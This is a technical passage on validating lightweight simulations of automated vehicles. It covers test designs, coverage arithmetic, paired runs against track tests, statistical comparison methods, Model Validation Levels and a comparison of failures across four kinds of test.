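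Polack and colleagues therefore keep the sideways acceleration below 0.5μ*g*, where μ is the road's friction coefficient. On the 31-metre circle, that allows about 44 km/h when μ is 1 and 31 km/h when μ is 0.5. They derived the limit by comparing the bicycle model with a more detailed simulation on constant curves, not by measuring a real car.

Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, compared four models with a real car, an Audi A6, over about 45 minutes of driving. All four models include tyre forces, but their errors still rose when the sideways acceleration passed about 0.5 *g*. The average error in sideways speed rose from 0.020 to 0.038 m/s for the simplest model and from 0.012 to 0.018 m/s for the four-wheel model. The researchers reset each model to the measured state every 0.02 seconds. A simulation runs without these resets, so such errors can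 accumulate.

A lightweight simulator should at least prevent physically impossible turns. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment for driving software, caps sideways acceleration because its bicycle model could otherwise corner at several *g*. When a car brakes in a straight line, the equations reduce to v̇ = *a*, and the modeller has to cap the deceleration at roughly μ*g*, where μ is the friction coefficient. From 60 km/h, that cap gives a stopping distance of about 18 m when μ is 0.8 and 35 m when it is 0.4. The cap can represent an evenly slippery road, but not one with ice under the wheels on one side.

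Some simulators simplify control as well, by moving the car to exactly the position it planned. In *MultiDrive*, Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues (2025) ran the same planner in one such simulator and in a detailed one, where a controller had to follow the plan with throttle and steering. Across 78 scenarios, an average run took 14 seconds in the simple simulator and 182 seconds in the detailed one. They also varied the radius and angle of a bend, and found that the car's paths in the two simulators moved further apart as the bend became sharper. They used this grid of bends to map where the planner's assumptions stop being reliable, although every run had to start from a standstill.

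### Simplifying other road users

A pedestrian in a lightweight model usually follows a fixed path at a constant speed. Simulated drivers often use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Such rules can also be combined with realistic images. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) moves the traffic with a bicycle model and the Intelligent Driver Model ten times per second, then generates camera images of the result.

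Simulated drivers who follow this formula pay perfect attention and almost always brake in time. If the automated car stops for no reason, the simulated car behind it stops too, so the tests miss a fault that would cause rear-end collisions on the road. To catch this fault, the modeller can give some simulated drivers a long reaction time, or measure the automated car's braking and treat a needless emergency stop as a failure. Scooters need a different model. *GM3* (2025) points out that the bicycle model ignores leaning and sideways slip and does not extend to small vehicles with other wheel layouts.

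### Choosing factors and ranges

The team starts its list of factors with the manufacturer's declared operating conditions and adds others from accident reports and the engineers' own suspicions. It then connects each factor to something in the model, such as light to a detection probability. To catch a missing connection quickly, the team can move one factor from its lowest to its highest value and hold the rest constant. If the clearance does not change in several such trials, either the factor is unimportant or the connection is missing.

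Ranges should extend somewhat beyond what the team expects. A walking speed range of 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, for example, excludes a running child. Failures clustered at the edge of a range are a sign that it is too narrow, because more failures probably lie just outside. If most of the failures in the braking example occur at 2.5 m/s, the team should extend the range until the failure rate levels off or the speeds become impossible.

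Many factors also depend on each other. Heavy rain lowers grip, darkens the scene and makes people hurry. If the team draws each factor independently, it will get dry-road grip in a downpour, and engineers may waste days on failures that could never happen. Common combinations will also get too few runs. One remedy is to draw the weather first and then draw grip and light from ranges that suit it. The team should be careful about ruling out combinations completely, since unusual ones such as ice under a clear sky do occur.

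For live tests, where every run is expensive and the results vary, a small designed experiment can show which factors matter. A Department of Defense guidebook describes one for a system that protects helicopters from heat-seeking missiles. About 34 runs give an 80% chance of detecting each factor's effect and each two-factor interaction, provided the effects are twice as large as the random variation. The guidebook compares this with 162 runs for all combinations, but the levels it lists give only 48 combinations, so the design may save far fewer runs than the comparison suggests.

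### Placing the runs

| Design | Runs for six factors | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, five levels | 15,625 | Seeing the result of every combination of levels | Tests nothing between the levels |
| All pairs | 25 | Faults that two settings trigger together | Misses most faults that need three settings |
| All triples | 125 | Faults that three settings trigger together | Tests nothing between the levels |
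| Latin hypercube | 60 as a start | Numerical factors with smooth effects, fitting a surrogate model | A badly chosen one leaves large gaps |
| Independent random points | Any number | Simple probability calculations | Points clump by chance |

A full factorial grid is easy to read but gives duplicate results when some factors have no effect. If three of the six factors do nothing, its 15,625 runs produce only 125 different results.

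A Latin hypercube avoids this by giving every run a new value of every factor. A five-run design divides each factor's range into five equal intervals and uses each interval once. The grid below shows this for the car's speed, from 20 to 60 km/h, and the distance at which the pedestrian steps out, from 10 to 60 m. The numbers in the grid identify the runs, which use the midpoints of their intervals.

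| Distance | 24 km/h | 32 km/h | 40 km/h | 48 km/h | 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | | 2 | | | |
| 45 m | | | | | 5 |
| 35 m | | | 3 | | |
| 25 m | 1 | | | | |
| 15 m | | | | 4 | |

Every row and every column contains one run, so five runs test five speeds and five distances. A third factor would need another shuffled list of five values but no extra runs.

The shuffle can leave important combinations untested. If it happened to pair the lowest speed with the shortest distance, the next lowest with the next shortest, and so on, the runs would lie on a diagonal, and none would test the most dangerous combination, a high speed with a nearby pedestrian. Software usually avoids this by comparing many candidate designs and choosing the one whose closest two points are furthest apart, known as a maximin design.

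The Department of Defense describes several variants. A sliced Latin hypercube gives each category, such as a type of road user, its own well-spread set of runs. A fast flexible filling design can leave out forbidden combinations. MaxPro designs stay well spread even if some factors turn out not to matter. As a starting point, the department suggests ten runs per factor, or 60 for the braking example. If light became a category with five values, the same guidance would give ten runs for each of the other five factors at each light value, or 250 in total. These figures assume that the clearance changes fairly smoothly, which may not hold for a system with a learned component.

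Combinatorial designs suit categories and on/off settings. An all-pairs design includes every combination of levels for every pair of factors. Six factors with five levels each form 15 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, which makes 375 combinations to cover. Each run covers 15 of them, so the design needs at least 25 runs, and 25 are enough. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 4 and the first two factors have levels *a* and *b*, the other four are set to *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by five. The 25 choices of *a* and *b* then cover every combination exactly once.

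If a failure needs three particular levels together, such as dusk, high speed and a mostly hidden pedestrian, those 25 runs can include at most 25 of the 125 possible triples, so they will miss at least four out of five such failures. An all-triples design catches all of them in 125 runs, which takes about two minutes if the model takes one second per run.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose failures fill a fraction *p* of the space the team is sampling. One random run misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

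| Fraction that fails | 60 runs all miss | 15,625 runs all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | About 2 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 98% |

Sixty runs may therefore be enough to fit a surrogate model, but they are too few to find rare failures reliably. A team needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, where *p* is the fraction of runs that fail. If that fraction is one in 1,000, the team needs 3,000 runs, which take 50 minutes with the lightweight model and just over four days with the detailed simulation.

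In six dimensions, a region that fills one thousandth of the space can be quite large, such as a block that spans 32% of the range of every factor. A block that spans a tenth of every range fills one millionth of the space, and 15,625 random runs would probably miss it. Finding it with 95% probability would take three million runs, or about five weeks on one machine. Guided searches are meant to find such regions sooner by using earlier results to choose the next run.

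The formula does not apply to a grid. Suppose the car fails only between 41 and 44 km/h, perhaps because of an error in the code that switches between two braking modes. That is 7.5% of the speed range. A grid with speeds of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h misses the failure in all 15,625 runs. Sixty random runs would have a 99% chance of finding it, and a 60-run Latin hypercube would always place at least four runs in that range.

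### Failures outside the model

This arithmetic covers only failures that the model can produce. If low sun blinds the camera but the model doesn't include glare, the failing fraction inside the model is zero, and the probability of missing the failure is (1 − 0)ᴺ = 1 for any number of runs. A result such as "15,625 runs, no failures" is therefore evidence only about the model's six factors, and only for faults in the parts that the model contains.

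Even a model with a glare setting covers only the factors that somebody listed. Piazzoni and colleagues note that an object's colour and material can affect detection even though the planner never uses them, and that laser scanners have difficulty with dark, non-reflective surfaces. A team that thinks only about braking might list speed and distance but omit the colour and material of the pedestrian's coat. Its tests could then cover the listed factors thoroughly while every simulated pedestrian was equally easy to see.

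The team can't calculate how much of reality a list of factors covers, because nobody can count the missing ones. It can keep a second list of the factors and effects it has left out, with the reason for each. The team can also use this second list to choose high-fidelity tests. If glare is on it, for example, a track session at sunset will teach the team more than further runs of a lightweight model that omits glare.

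### Slow software and results that change

The simulated world can take very little compute to run. *SceneFactory* (2026) reports that GPUDrive, a simulator built on the bicycle model, reaches a peak speed of 2.3 million agent-steps per second, where one agent-step moves one road user forward by one time step. At that speed, GPUDrive could simulate all 15,625 braking runs in about a second if each run lasted eight seconds, with two road users and ten steps per second.

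The driving software is usually much slower. In *AETHER*, each step represents a quarter of a second, and the planner alone takes 0.65 seconds to compute it. Even if everything else took no time, a 12-second run would take 31 seconds, and 15,625 runs would take more than five days on one machine. A team with software this slow can use more machines or accept fewer runs.

When the software is slow, testers must also decide how to run the simulated clock. Kaufeld and colleagues pause it until the planner has finished, which keeps computing delays out of the results. This also hides the real danger of a slow planner, because a car at 36 km/h travels 6.5 m in 0.65 seconds. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) cannot pause the clock because it lets a person drive among automated cars. It runs the world and the planner in separate threads and checks that simulated time keeps pace with real time, so its results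 can depend on how busy the computer is. A good compromise for automated runs is to pause the clock but apply each decision only after a delay measured on the car's own computer.

A time step that is too long can also cause errors. *WorldOcc* (2026) found that holding one steering command for a whole coarse step made the simulated car weave on curved roads, and fixed this by updating the car's motion 20 times per second. The step is too long if halving it changes any verdicts.

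Repeated runs can also give different results, which is expected with a perception error model because it draws its errors at random. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore ran each set-up 500 times. When the camera-only car followed a slower vehicle, it came within a metre of that vehicle in 62% of runs, so a single run would have had a 38% chance of making the car look safe. The result for a case like this is a probability of failure rather than a simple pass or fail, and 500 runs estimate that probability to within about four percentage points.

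To distinguish intended randomness from a fault, the team can run the same case twice with the same random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random draws. The two logs should be identical. If they differ, the cause is probably thread timing or some other uncontrolled effect, and engineers will have trouble reproducing the failures they need to repair. If the logs match and the model has no random parts, repeating a run gives no new information, and it is better to test a new combination of conditions.

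## Checking the lightweight model against higher-fidelity tests

Testers often check a lightweight simulation by repeating a sample of its scenarios in a higher-fidelity test. Koopman and Wagner (2018) argued in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* that this is not enough, and that testers should design higher-fidelity tests to check the assumptions and simplifications of the lower-fidelity ones.

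In the braking example, suppose the lightweight model assumes that the camera detects the pedestrian as soon as they step out from behind the van. Repeating twenty simulated crossings on a dry track at noon would test this assumption only weakly, even if the car passed all twenty as the model predicted, because noon is when the assumption is most likely to hold. A better test would be to drive towards a dummy at sunset and log when the camera detects it. One evening of this could show that the assumption is wrong, and that result would be relevant to all 3,125 combinations with the same light level.

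Koopman and Wagner also recommend observation points inside systems with learned components, so that testers can see whether a vehicle passes for the right reason. Testers also need these points when comparing tests, because two errors can cancel. Suppose the lightweight model detects the pedestrian 0.3 seconds too early but assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² when the real car reaches 7.1 m/s². At 36 km/h, each error shifts the predicted stopping point by about three metres, in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel. At 20 km/h, the real car needs about 0.7 m more than the model predicts, which is enough to turn a predicted pass into a failure. A team that logs only the final clearance at 36 km/h would miss both errors, but one that also logs detection times and deceleration would see them on the first run.

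### From assumptions to paired runs

The argument can be turned into a procedure with five steps:

1. List the model's assumptions, with the conditions under which each should hold.
2. For each assumption, choose the cheapest test that could refute it, and write down beforehand what result would do so.
3. Run the same scenarios in the lightweight model and in the more faithful test. Each such pair is a paired run.
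4. Record every disagreement, including differences in intermediate measurements.
5. Repair the model, or restrict its use to the conditions where it agrees.

| Assumption | Test that could refute it | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects a visible pedestrian at once | Track drive towards a dummy at sunset | Detection more than 0.03 s late |
| The car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road | Emergency stops on an empty track | Less than 7.8 m/s² |
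| The software responds within 0.1 s | Bench test of the car's computer under full load | A response more than 0.03 s late |
| Pedestrians cross at a constant speed | Video of real crossings | Many people stop or turn back |

The first three limits come from the error tolerance of 0.5 m. At 60 km/h a car travels 0.5 m in 0.03 seconds, and a drop in deceleration from 8 to 7.8 m/s² lengthens the stop by about the same distance. An error as large as any one of these limits uses up the whole tolerance, so a team that expects several small errors at once should set stricter limits. If the detector misses a single frame from a camera that delivers ten per second, the 0.1-second delay is more than three times the 0.03-second limit.

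Only one of these tests needs both a car and a pedestrian dummy. A detailed simulation would be a poor choice for most of them, because it may contain the same assumption as the lightweight model. If both simulators take their braking limit from the same data sheet, their limits will match whether or not the data sheet is right.

Engineers can list a lightweight model's assumptions most easily while they are simplifying it. *Multi-Fidelity Digital Twins* (2021) proposes a library of simplified subsystems, each stored with its assumptions. In the paper's example, replacing a vehicle model's object detection with a simpler version cut the test time by 90% and changed the results very little. A tester who takes that version from the library can use its stored assumptions to see which conditions it suits.

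Paired runs need matching inputs, which are hard to arrange on a real road. A driver asked to approach at 40 km/h may arrive at 41.3. It is easier to run the live test first, measure what happened and then simulate it. Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, did this with a prototype car travelling at 100 km/h when another vehicle cut in and braked. Satellite positioning with a reference antenna gave both cars' positions to within about a centimetre. The researchers then compared the input and output of every step, from the sensors through the scenario file to the simulation, to find where each error arose.

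The prototype's own sensors consistently placed the other vehicle about 1.4 m too far away. When the researchers simulated the drive from the accurate positions, the other vehicle appeared nearer to the driving software than it had on the road, and the software behaved differently. Converting the sensor data into a scenario file also corrected some of the speed errors, so the simulated car received cleaner data than the real one had. A team that compared only the final results might have blamed the vehicle model for the disagreement. To address this, the researchers added a sensor model fitted to the scenario.

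Once the team knows the cause, it can decide whether to fix the lightweight model or limit where it is used. A wrong delay is easy to correct. If the disagreements occur only at dusk and nobody can model the detector's behaviour there, the team can keep the lightweight model for daylight and run the dusk cases in a test that includes the real detector. *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), training material from the engineering society ASME, distinguishes the validation domain, where testers have compared the model with measurements, from the intended-use domain. If the intended use includes conditions outside the validation domain, the model's accuracy there is an extrapolation.

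### Where to place the costly runs

Higher-fidelity runs are most useful in three places, and each answers a different need.

Near the pass/fail boundary, a small error in the model's prediction can change the result. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 15,625 combinations had a predicted clearance between 0.5 and 1.5 m. Running both the model and the higher-fidelity test on combinations from this group shows how often the model predicts the wrong result near the boundary.

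High-fidelity tests are most likely to expose a large error in conditions where the lightweight model's simplifications are least likely to hold. The team can identify some of these conditions, such as emergency braking on a wet road, from the model's equations. It can find others by changing an assumption and rerunning the whole lightweight set. If an extra 0.2 seconds of detection delay changes the verdict in 900 cases, those verdicts depend heavily on the assumed delay. The Department of Defense similarly recommends collecting more live data on inputs that strongly affect a model's results than on those that don't.

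Only randomly chosen cases can both reveal an error nobody suspected and let a team estimate how common it is. If a team picks ten suspicious cases and the lightweight model disagrees with the high-fidelity test in five, it has learned where the model fails, but the model's overall error rate could be 40% or 0.1%. A random sample gives a disagreement rate only for the set it was drawn from, so a sample from the grid does not give the rate for real roads.

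The team can still sample some groups more heavily if it draws at random within each group and weights the results by group size. Suppose it tests 30 of the 2,000 close cases and 60 of the other 13,625, and finds six disagreements in the first group and none in the second. Pooling the 90 pairs would give a disagreement rate of 6.7%. The weighted estimate is (2,000 × 20% + 13,625 × 0%) / 15,625, or 2.6%. This calculation excludes any hand-picked cases.

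### Comparing verdicts

The simplest comparison is a two-by-two table of verdicts. The table below shows invented results for 100 random pairs from a more demanding set of crossings.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the lightweight model | 78 | 4 missed failures | 82 |
| Fails in the lightweight model | 8 false alarms | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

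The two tests agreed in 88% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 86% that a model would achieve by always predicting a pass. The lightweight model missed four of the 14 real failures, or 29%, which matters to teams using it to search for faults. About 5% of its passes were wrong, which matters to teams that want to accept passes without further testing. Of the failures it reported, 44% were false alarms, a rate engineers can use to estimate how much time they will lose on them. Teams should publish the counts of correct and incorrect passes and failures, because readers can't work out the other percentages from any one of them.

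Comparing overall failure rates hides much of the disagreement between the model and the track tests on individual cases. The model predicted failure in 18% of the cases and the track tests found it in 14%, which looks close. If the model had missed eight failures and raised eight false alarms, the two rates would match exactly, even though 16 of its predictions would be wrong.

Fisher's exact test compares overall rates when the simulated and live runs are not paired. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if both sources had the same success rate. The Department of Defense gives an example in which a model succeeds in 8 of 22 runs and the real system succeeds in 1 of 4. The p-value is 1, so the test provides no evidence of a difference. But with only four live runs, the test had little chance of finding one, because the result would have reached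 the usual 5% significance level only if all four had succeeded.

### When no pair disagrees

A clean set of comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. As in the arithmetic of coverage, *n* random pairs all agree with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true disagreement rate is *p*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

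If 60 pairs of tests show no disagreement, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is 4.9%. For a larger number of pairs, *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*. Suppose the team draws all 60 from the 15,325 cases that passed in the lightweight model, and all 60 pass again. Up to about 750 missed failures could remain, more than twice the 300 failures found with the model. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 pairs without a disagreement, which would take 62 days on the track.

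The bound also requires that nobody has adjusted the model to fit those pairs. If the team finds three disagreements, repairs the model and reruns the same 60 scenarios, a perfect score shows that the repair worked on those scenarios but is weak evidence that the model is accurate on others, so the team needs a fresh random set. Teams that expect several rounds of repair should set aside some live results at the start and not look at them until the model is finished.

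### Comparing measurements

Comparing measurements gives more information about the lightweight model than comparing pass/fail results. If the model predicts a clearance of 3.0 m and the higher-fidelity test measures 1.1 m, both count as a pass, but the difference is a clear sign that the model may be inaccurate.

A t-test is commonly used to check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose 20 random pairs give an average error of 0.10 m, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. The 95% confidence interval for the average error runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 m. This excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. A team that relied only on the test would reject the model, even though its average error is a fifth of the tolerance. With only four noisy pairs, the test might have found no significant difference, and the same team would have accepted the model.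 More data makes this test harder to pass, even for a model that is good enough.

An equivalence test avoids the problem by starting from the assumption that the average error is too large, which the team needs enough evidence to reject. Here the whole interval lies within 0.5 m of zero, so the model passes.

To rely on single predictions, the team needs to check the spread of individual errors as well as their average. A tolerance interval gives a range that contains a stated share of individual errors. For these 20 pairs, an interval that covers 95% of errors with 95% confidence runs from −0.45 to +0.65 m, if the errors follow a normal distribution. The team therefore cannot yet claim that the model stays within 0.5 m in 95% of cases, and needs either more pairs or a wider limit.

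For models with random elements, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions of results for one combination of conditions. For each clearance, it calculates the share of runs at or below that value in each data set, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The difference is significant at the 5% level if this gap exceeds roughly 1.36 × √[(*m* + *n*)/(*mn*)], where *m* and *n* are the numbers of simulated and live runs. With 500 simulated runs and 20 live ones, the threshold is 31 percentage points. If the real car has a near miss in one run out of ten and the model never does, those runs create a gap of only ten points, so the test probably won't detect the difference.

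Fisher's combined probability test combines the p-values from several conditions by adding up −2 ln *p* and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution. Five independent tests that each give *p* = 0.10 together give about 0.01. The team should then look for the conditions with the smallest p-values, since the model may be wrong only there. For more precision, the analyst can fit one regression to all the data and include the source (model or track) as a factor. An interaction between source and light then means that the model's error changes with the light.

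Validation methods differ in how well they catch bad models. *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* (Su, McCarty and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to measure this. A team can roughly check its validation plan before booking the track. It adds a known error, such as half a metre at dusk, to a copy of the model, uses the original to simulate track results, and runs the planned comparison between the copy and those results. If the comparison doesn't detect the error, the plan needs more runs or a different test.

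### Comparing predicted probabilities

A model with random elements may predict a 60% chance of success, and a single live run can neither confirm nor contradict that. Over many runs, the team can check the model's calibration (whether events with a predicted chance of 60% happen about 60% of the time) and its discrimination (whether successes tend to have higher predicted chances of success than failures).

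The Department of Defense gives an invented data set of 23 live runs:

| Predicted chance of success | Runs | Successes | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 60% | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The calibration looks good, although three runs are too few to say much about the 30% group. Discrimination is weaker. Pairing each of the 14 successes with each of the nine failures gives 126 pairs. The success had the higher prediction in 56 pairs, the failure had it in 15, and the rest were ties. The *C* index counts each tie as half and comes to 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A team could use these predictions to estimate an overall success rate, but they would be poor at identifying which cases will fail.

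The Brier score covers both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The score here is 0.22, and the guidebook treats anything above 0.25 as no better than a coin toss. That benchmark is too lenient when failures are rare. If 5% of runs fail, a model that predicts a 5% chance of failure every time scores about 0.05 without distinguishing between cases. The team should compare its model's score with the score of that constant prediction instead of 0.25.

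### Model Validation Levels

Model Validation Levels condense such comparisons into one score from 0 to 9. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends them for measuring validity quickly and tracking it over time. The score combines fidelity, the authority of the referent (the trusted data), and how much of the intended scope the data cover.

Weeks, Jones and Key (2022), in *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation*, derive the fidelity formula that the guidebook uses:

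*f* = exp[−½((x̄ₘ − x̄ᵣ)/*s*ᵣ)²] × exp[−(*s*ₘ − *s*ᵣ)²/(*s*ₘ*s*ᵣ)]

Here x̄ₘ and x̄ᵣ are the average results of the model and the referent, and *s*ₘ and *s*ᵣ are their spreads. Each spread equals √(SD² + δ²/12), where SD is the standard deviation of repeated runs and δ is the resolution, the width of the range within which the true value could lie. The first factor measures how closely the averages match, and the second measures how closely the spreads match. Each factor equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows.

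Suppose the model detects a pedestrian at an average distance of 20.5 m with a spread of 0.8 m, and the track tests give 20.0 m with a spread of 1.0 m. The first factor is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, and the second is exp(−0.05), or 0.95. Multiplying them gives a fidelity of about 0.84.

The authority scale ranks the source of the data. *Elements of a Mathematical Framework for Model Validation Levels* (Provost, Weeks and colleagues, 2022) gives each level on the scale a weight and multiplies the fidelity by that weight.

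| Level | Referent in the 2025 guidebook | Weight in the 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Operational real-world data | 1.00 |
| 8 | Live system test | 0.61 |
| 7 | Prototype field test | 0.37 |
| 6 | Hardware- or software-in-the-loop test | 0.22 |
| 5 | Lab-scale system test | 0.14 |
| 4 | Lab test of integrated components | 0.08 |
| 3 | Lab test of a component | 0.05 |
| 2 | Physics predictions | 0.03 |
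| 1 | Expert judgement | 0.02 |

Each level's weight is about 61% of the weight for the next level up. A model whose average is one spread away from the referent's also has an accuracy score of about 0.61, so an error of that size lowers the model by one level. A fidelity of 0.84 against live tests gives 0.84 × 0.61, or 0.51, which falls between the weights for levels 7 and 8. A model can never score above its best referent, so if the braking team compares its lightweight model only with a detailed software-in-the-loop simulation, the model can reach level 6 at most, however well the two agree.

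The order of the levels involves judgement. The 2022 framework placed full-scale prototypes at level 6 and production hardware benches at level 7, roughly the reverse of the guidebook's order. A fixed order also can't suit every question, since a hardware bench can represent computer timing more faithfully than a real drive does.

Scope coverage is the product of volume coverage, which measures how much of the intended operating space the data span, and density coverage, which measures how closely the data fill that part. Both range from 0 to 1. Volume coverage falls quickly as the number of factors grows. Track tests that span 80% of the range of each of six factors enclose at most 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the space. Volume coverage is a useful correction to reports that a model "matched the live data" when all the data came from one corner of the space. But Provost and colleagues acknowledge that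 no metric can determine whether the scope itself is right.

The fidelity score has a more serious weakness for pass/fail decisions, because it does not account for the pass threshold. Suppose the team passes the car if its average detection distance is at least the distance it needs to stop safely. The model predicts an average of 20.5 m, and the real average is 20.0 m. If the car needs 15 m, the predicted margin is 5.5 m and the half-metre error is harmless. If it needs 20.2 m, the predicted margin is 0.3 m and the model passes a car that should fail, but the fidelity score is 0.84 in both cases.

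The score also depends heavily on the spread of the data. With the error fixed at half a metre, the fidelity is 0.995 when both data sets have a spread of 5 m, but 0.04 when both have a spread of 0.2 m. Weeks and colleagues acknowledge that a highly variable referent makes the accuracy requirement less strict. The formula also squares the difference in averages, so a model that detects pedestrians half a metre too early scores the same as one that detects them half a metre too late, although only early detection, the optimistic error, causes missed failures.

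When two simulators without random elements are compared, the standard deviation is zero and only the resolution contributes to the spread. If the referent's resolution is 0.1 m, its spread is 0.03 m, and a 0.1 m difference between the averages gives an accuracy score of about 0.002. For such cases, the public software package by Provost and Stafford (2026), *Model Validation Levels*, includes a version that ignores the variability of the model's outputs.

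Small samples lower the fidelity score on average. In a hypothetical missile example, Weeks and colleagues compared 100 simulated flights with five live ones at each of four test points. At the point where model and reality matched almost perfectly, the true fidelity was 1.00, but the estimate from the sample was 0.90.

*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) argues that definitions of fidelity often lack formal rigour and proposes seven axioms to guide new ones. Model Validation Levels are precisely defined, and *Model validation levels* (Stafford, Provost and Jones, 2025) stresses that software can compute them automatically. This makes them practical for monitoring a model over many releases and for finding conditions where it has got worse. For a release decision, the team should compare the signed error with the margin, both in metres. The guidebook advises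 using the levels together with methods tailored to the case.

### Validating a chain of models

Teams often check the lightweight model against the detailed simulation, and the detailed simulation against the track, but never compare the lightweight model with the track directly. The errors can then add up. If the lightweight model stays within 0.5 m of the detailed simulation, and the detailed simulation stays within 0.3 m of the track, the lightweight model could differ from the track by up to 0.8 m. A case would then need a predicted clearance of 1.8 m to count as a clear pass, instead of the 1.5 m that seemed enough when only the 0.5 m error was counted.

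Disagreement rates add in the same way. If sixty random pairs at each of the two links show no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is 4.9% per link and 9.7% for the whole chain. Each link's limit holds with 95% confidence, but the confidence that both hold is only about 90%. Correlations can weaken even faster. If neighbouring tests correlate at 0.8, the correlation between the two ends could be as low as 0.28.

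These sums assume that both comparisons cover the same conditions. Suppose the team compares the two simulators at all light levels but runs track tests only in daylight. The team then has no check of either simulator against reality at dusk. The lightweight model may match the detailed one perfectly at dusk while both leave out the glare that blinds the real camera.

A few direct pairs between the lightweight model and the track are therefore worth the track time, even when both links look sound. Ten pairs take five hours and can expose a large error that both simulators share, though they can't establish a low error rate. The team should place several at the edges of the conditions that the track comparisons have covered so far.

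### Checking again after a change

Validation results may no longer hold after the software, the model or the intended use changes. The type of change determines which parts of the validation the team has to repeat.

If only the lightweight model changes, the live results are still valid because the real car is the same. The team can rerun the simulated half of every stored pair, which takes less than two minutes for 100 pairs, and check whether agreement has improved. As with any repair, the team still needs some fresh pairs to get an unbiased error rate.

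If the car's software changes, the stored live results describe a car that no longer exists. The list of assumptions then limits the work:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Detection tests in every light level, and the fit of any perception error model |
| New braking logic | Pairs with hard braking, especially on wet roads |
| New on-board computer | Response times under full load |
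| New version of the simulation software | The simulated half of all stored pairs |
| Wider operating conditions | New pairs in the added conditions |

A retrained detector does not change the tyres, so the results of the emergency stops on the empty track remain valid. But it may affect the braking logic in unexpected ways, for example by reporting positions that jump more from frame to frame, so the team should also run a few random pairs for each release. They can run these as a sequential test, which evaluates the evidence after every run. In a Department of Defense example, four failures in the first 11 runs were enough to conclude that a system's failure rate was too high, whereas a fixed-size test would have required 50 runs.

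Small changes are harder to judge, since a full recheck after each one would use up the budget. In *Defining the Meaning of a Major Modeling and Simulation Change*, Petty, Alldredge and colleagues (2012) developed a method for deciding when to recheck. It estimates the probability that skipping revalidation will lead to unacceptable consequences, given what changed in the model and what is at stake. The user lists the tasks the model represents and the components that carry them out, then marks those the change affects. A two-line change to the braking limit could therefore need a recheck even if a thousand new lines of graphics code do not.

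The researchers tested the method on written scenarios, and its recommendations correlated strongly with those of validation experts. This shows that the method reproduces expert judgement, but the experts could all miss the same problems, and the researchers did not follow real models to see which unchecked changes later caused harm. A team can collect that evidence itself by rechecking a random sample of the changes it considered too small to matter.

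## How often results carry over from cheap tests to costly ones

Published comparisons can give a team that has not yet run its own a rough idea of what to expect, but they do not give one general rate at which results carry over. In the most direct comparison for automated driving, a simulator reproduced none of the real car's failures and produced five that the real car never had. In robotics, learned simulators often rank competing robot programs well, but their estimates of how often each one succeeds can be wrong.

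### One car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the driving comparison in 2025, testing two driving systems on the small-scale car in their indoor laboratory. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, trained on 50 laps of real driving in one room. The modular system has separate programs for finding obstacles in depth-sensor data, planning a path and following it.

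Both systems drove three scenarios. In the easy one, two obstacles stood on straight stretches in clear view. In the hard one, an obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The third took place in a second room with a different track, floor and background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Failed runs | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
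|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop simulation missed all seven real failures, and the five failures it produced were false alarms. It matched the real results only in the three rows where the car never failed in any kind of test. Mixed-reality testing matched the real number of failures in every row.

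Two kinds of test can produce the same number of failures in different places, so the researchers also compared where the car failed. In the hard scenario, the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place in mixed reality as in the real world. With the vehicle in the loop, it failed twice, hitting a different obstacle and leaving the lane in a different area than it did in the real world.

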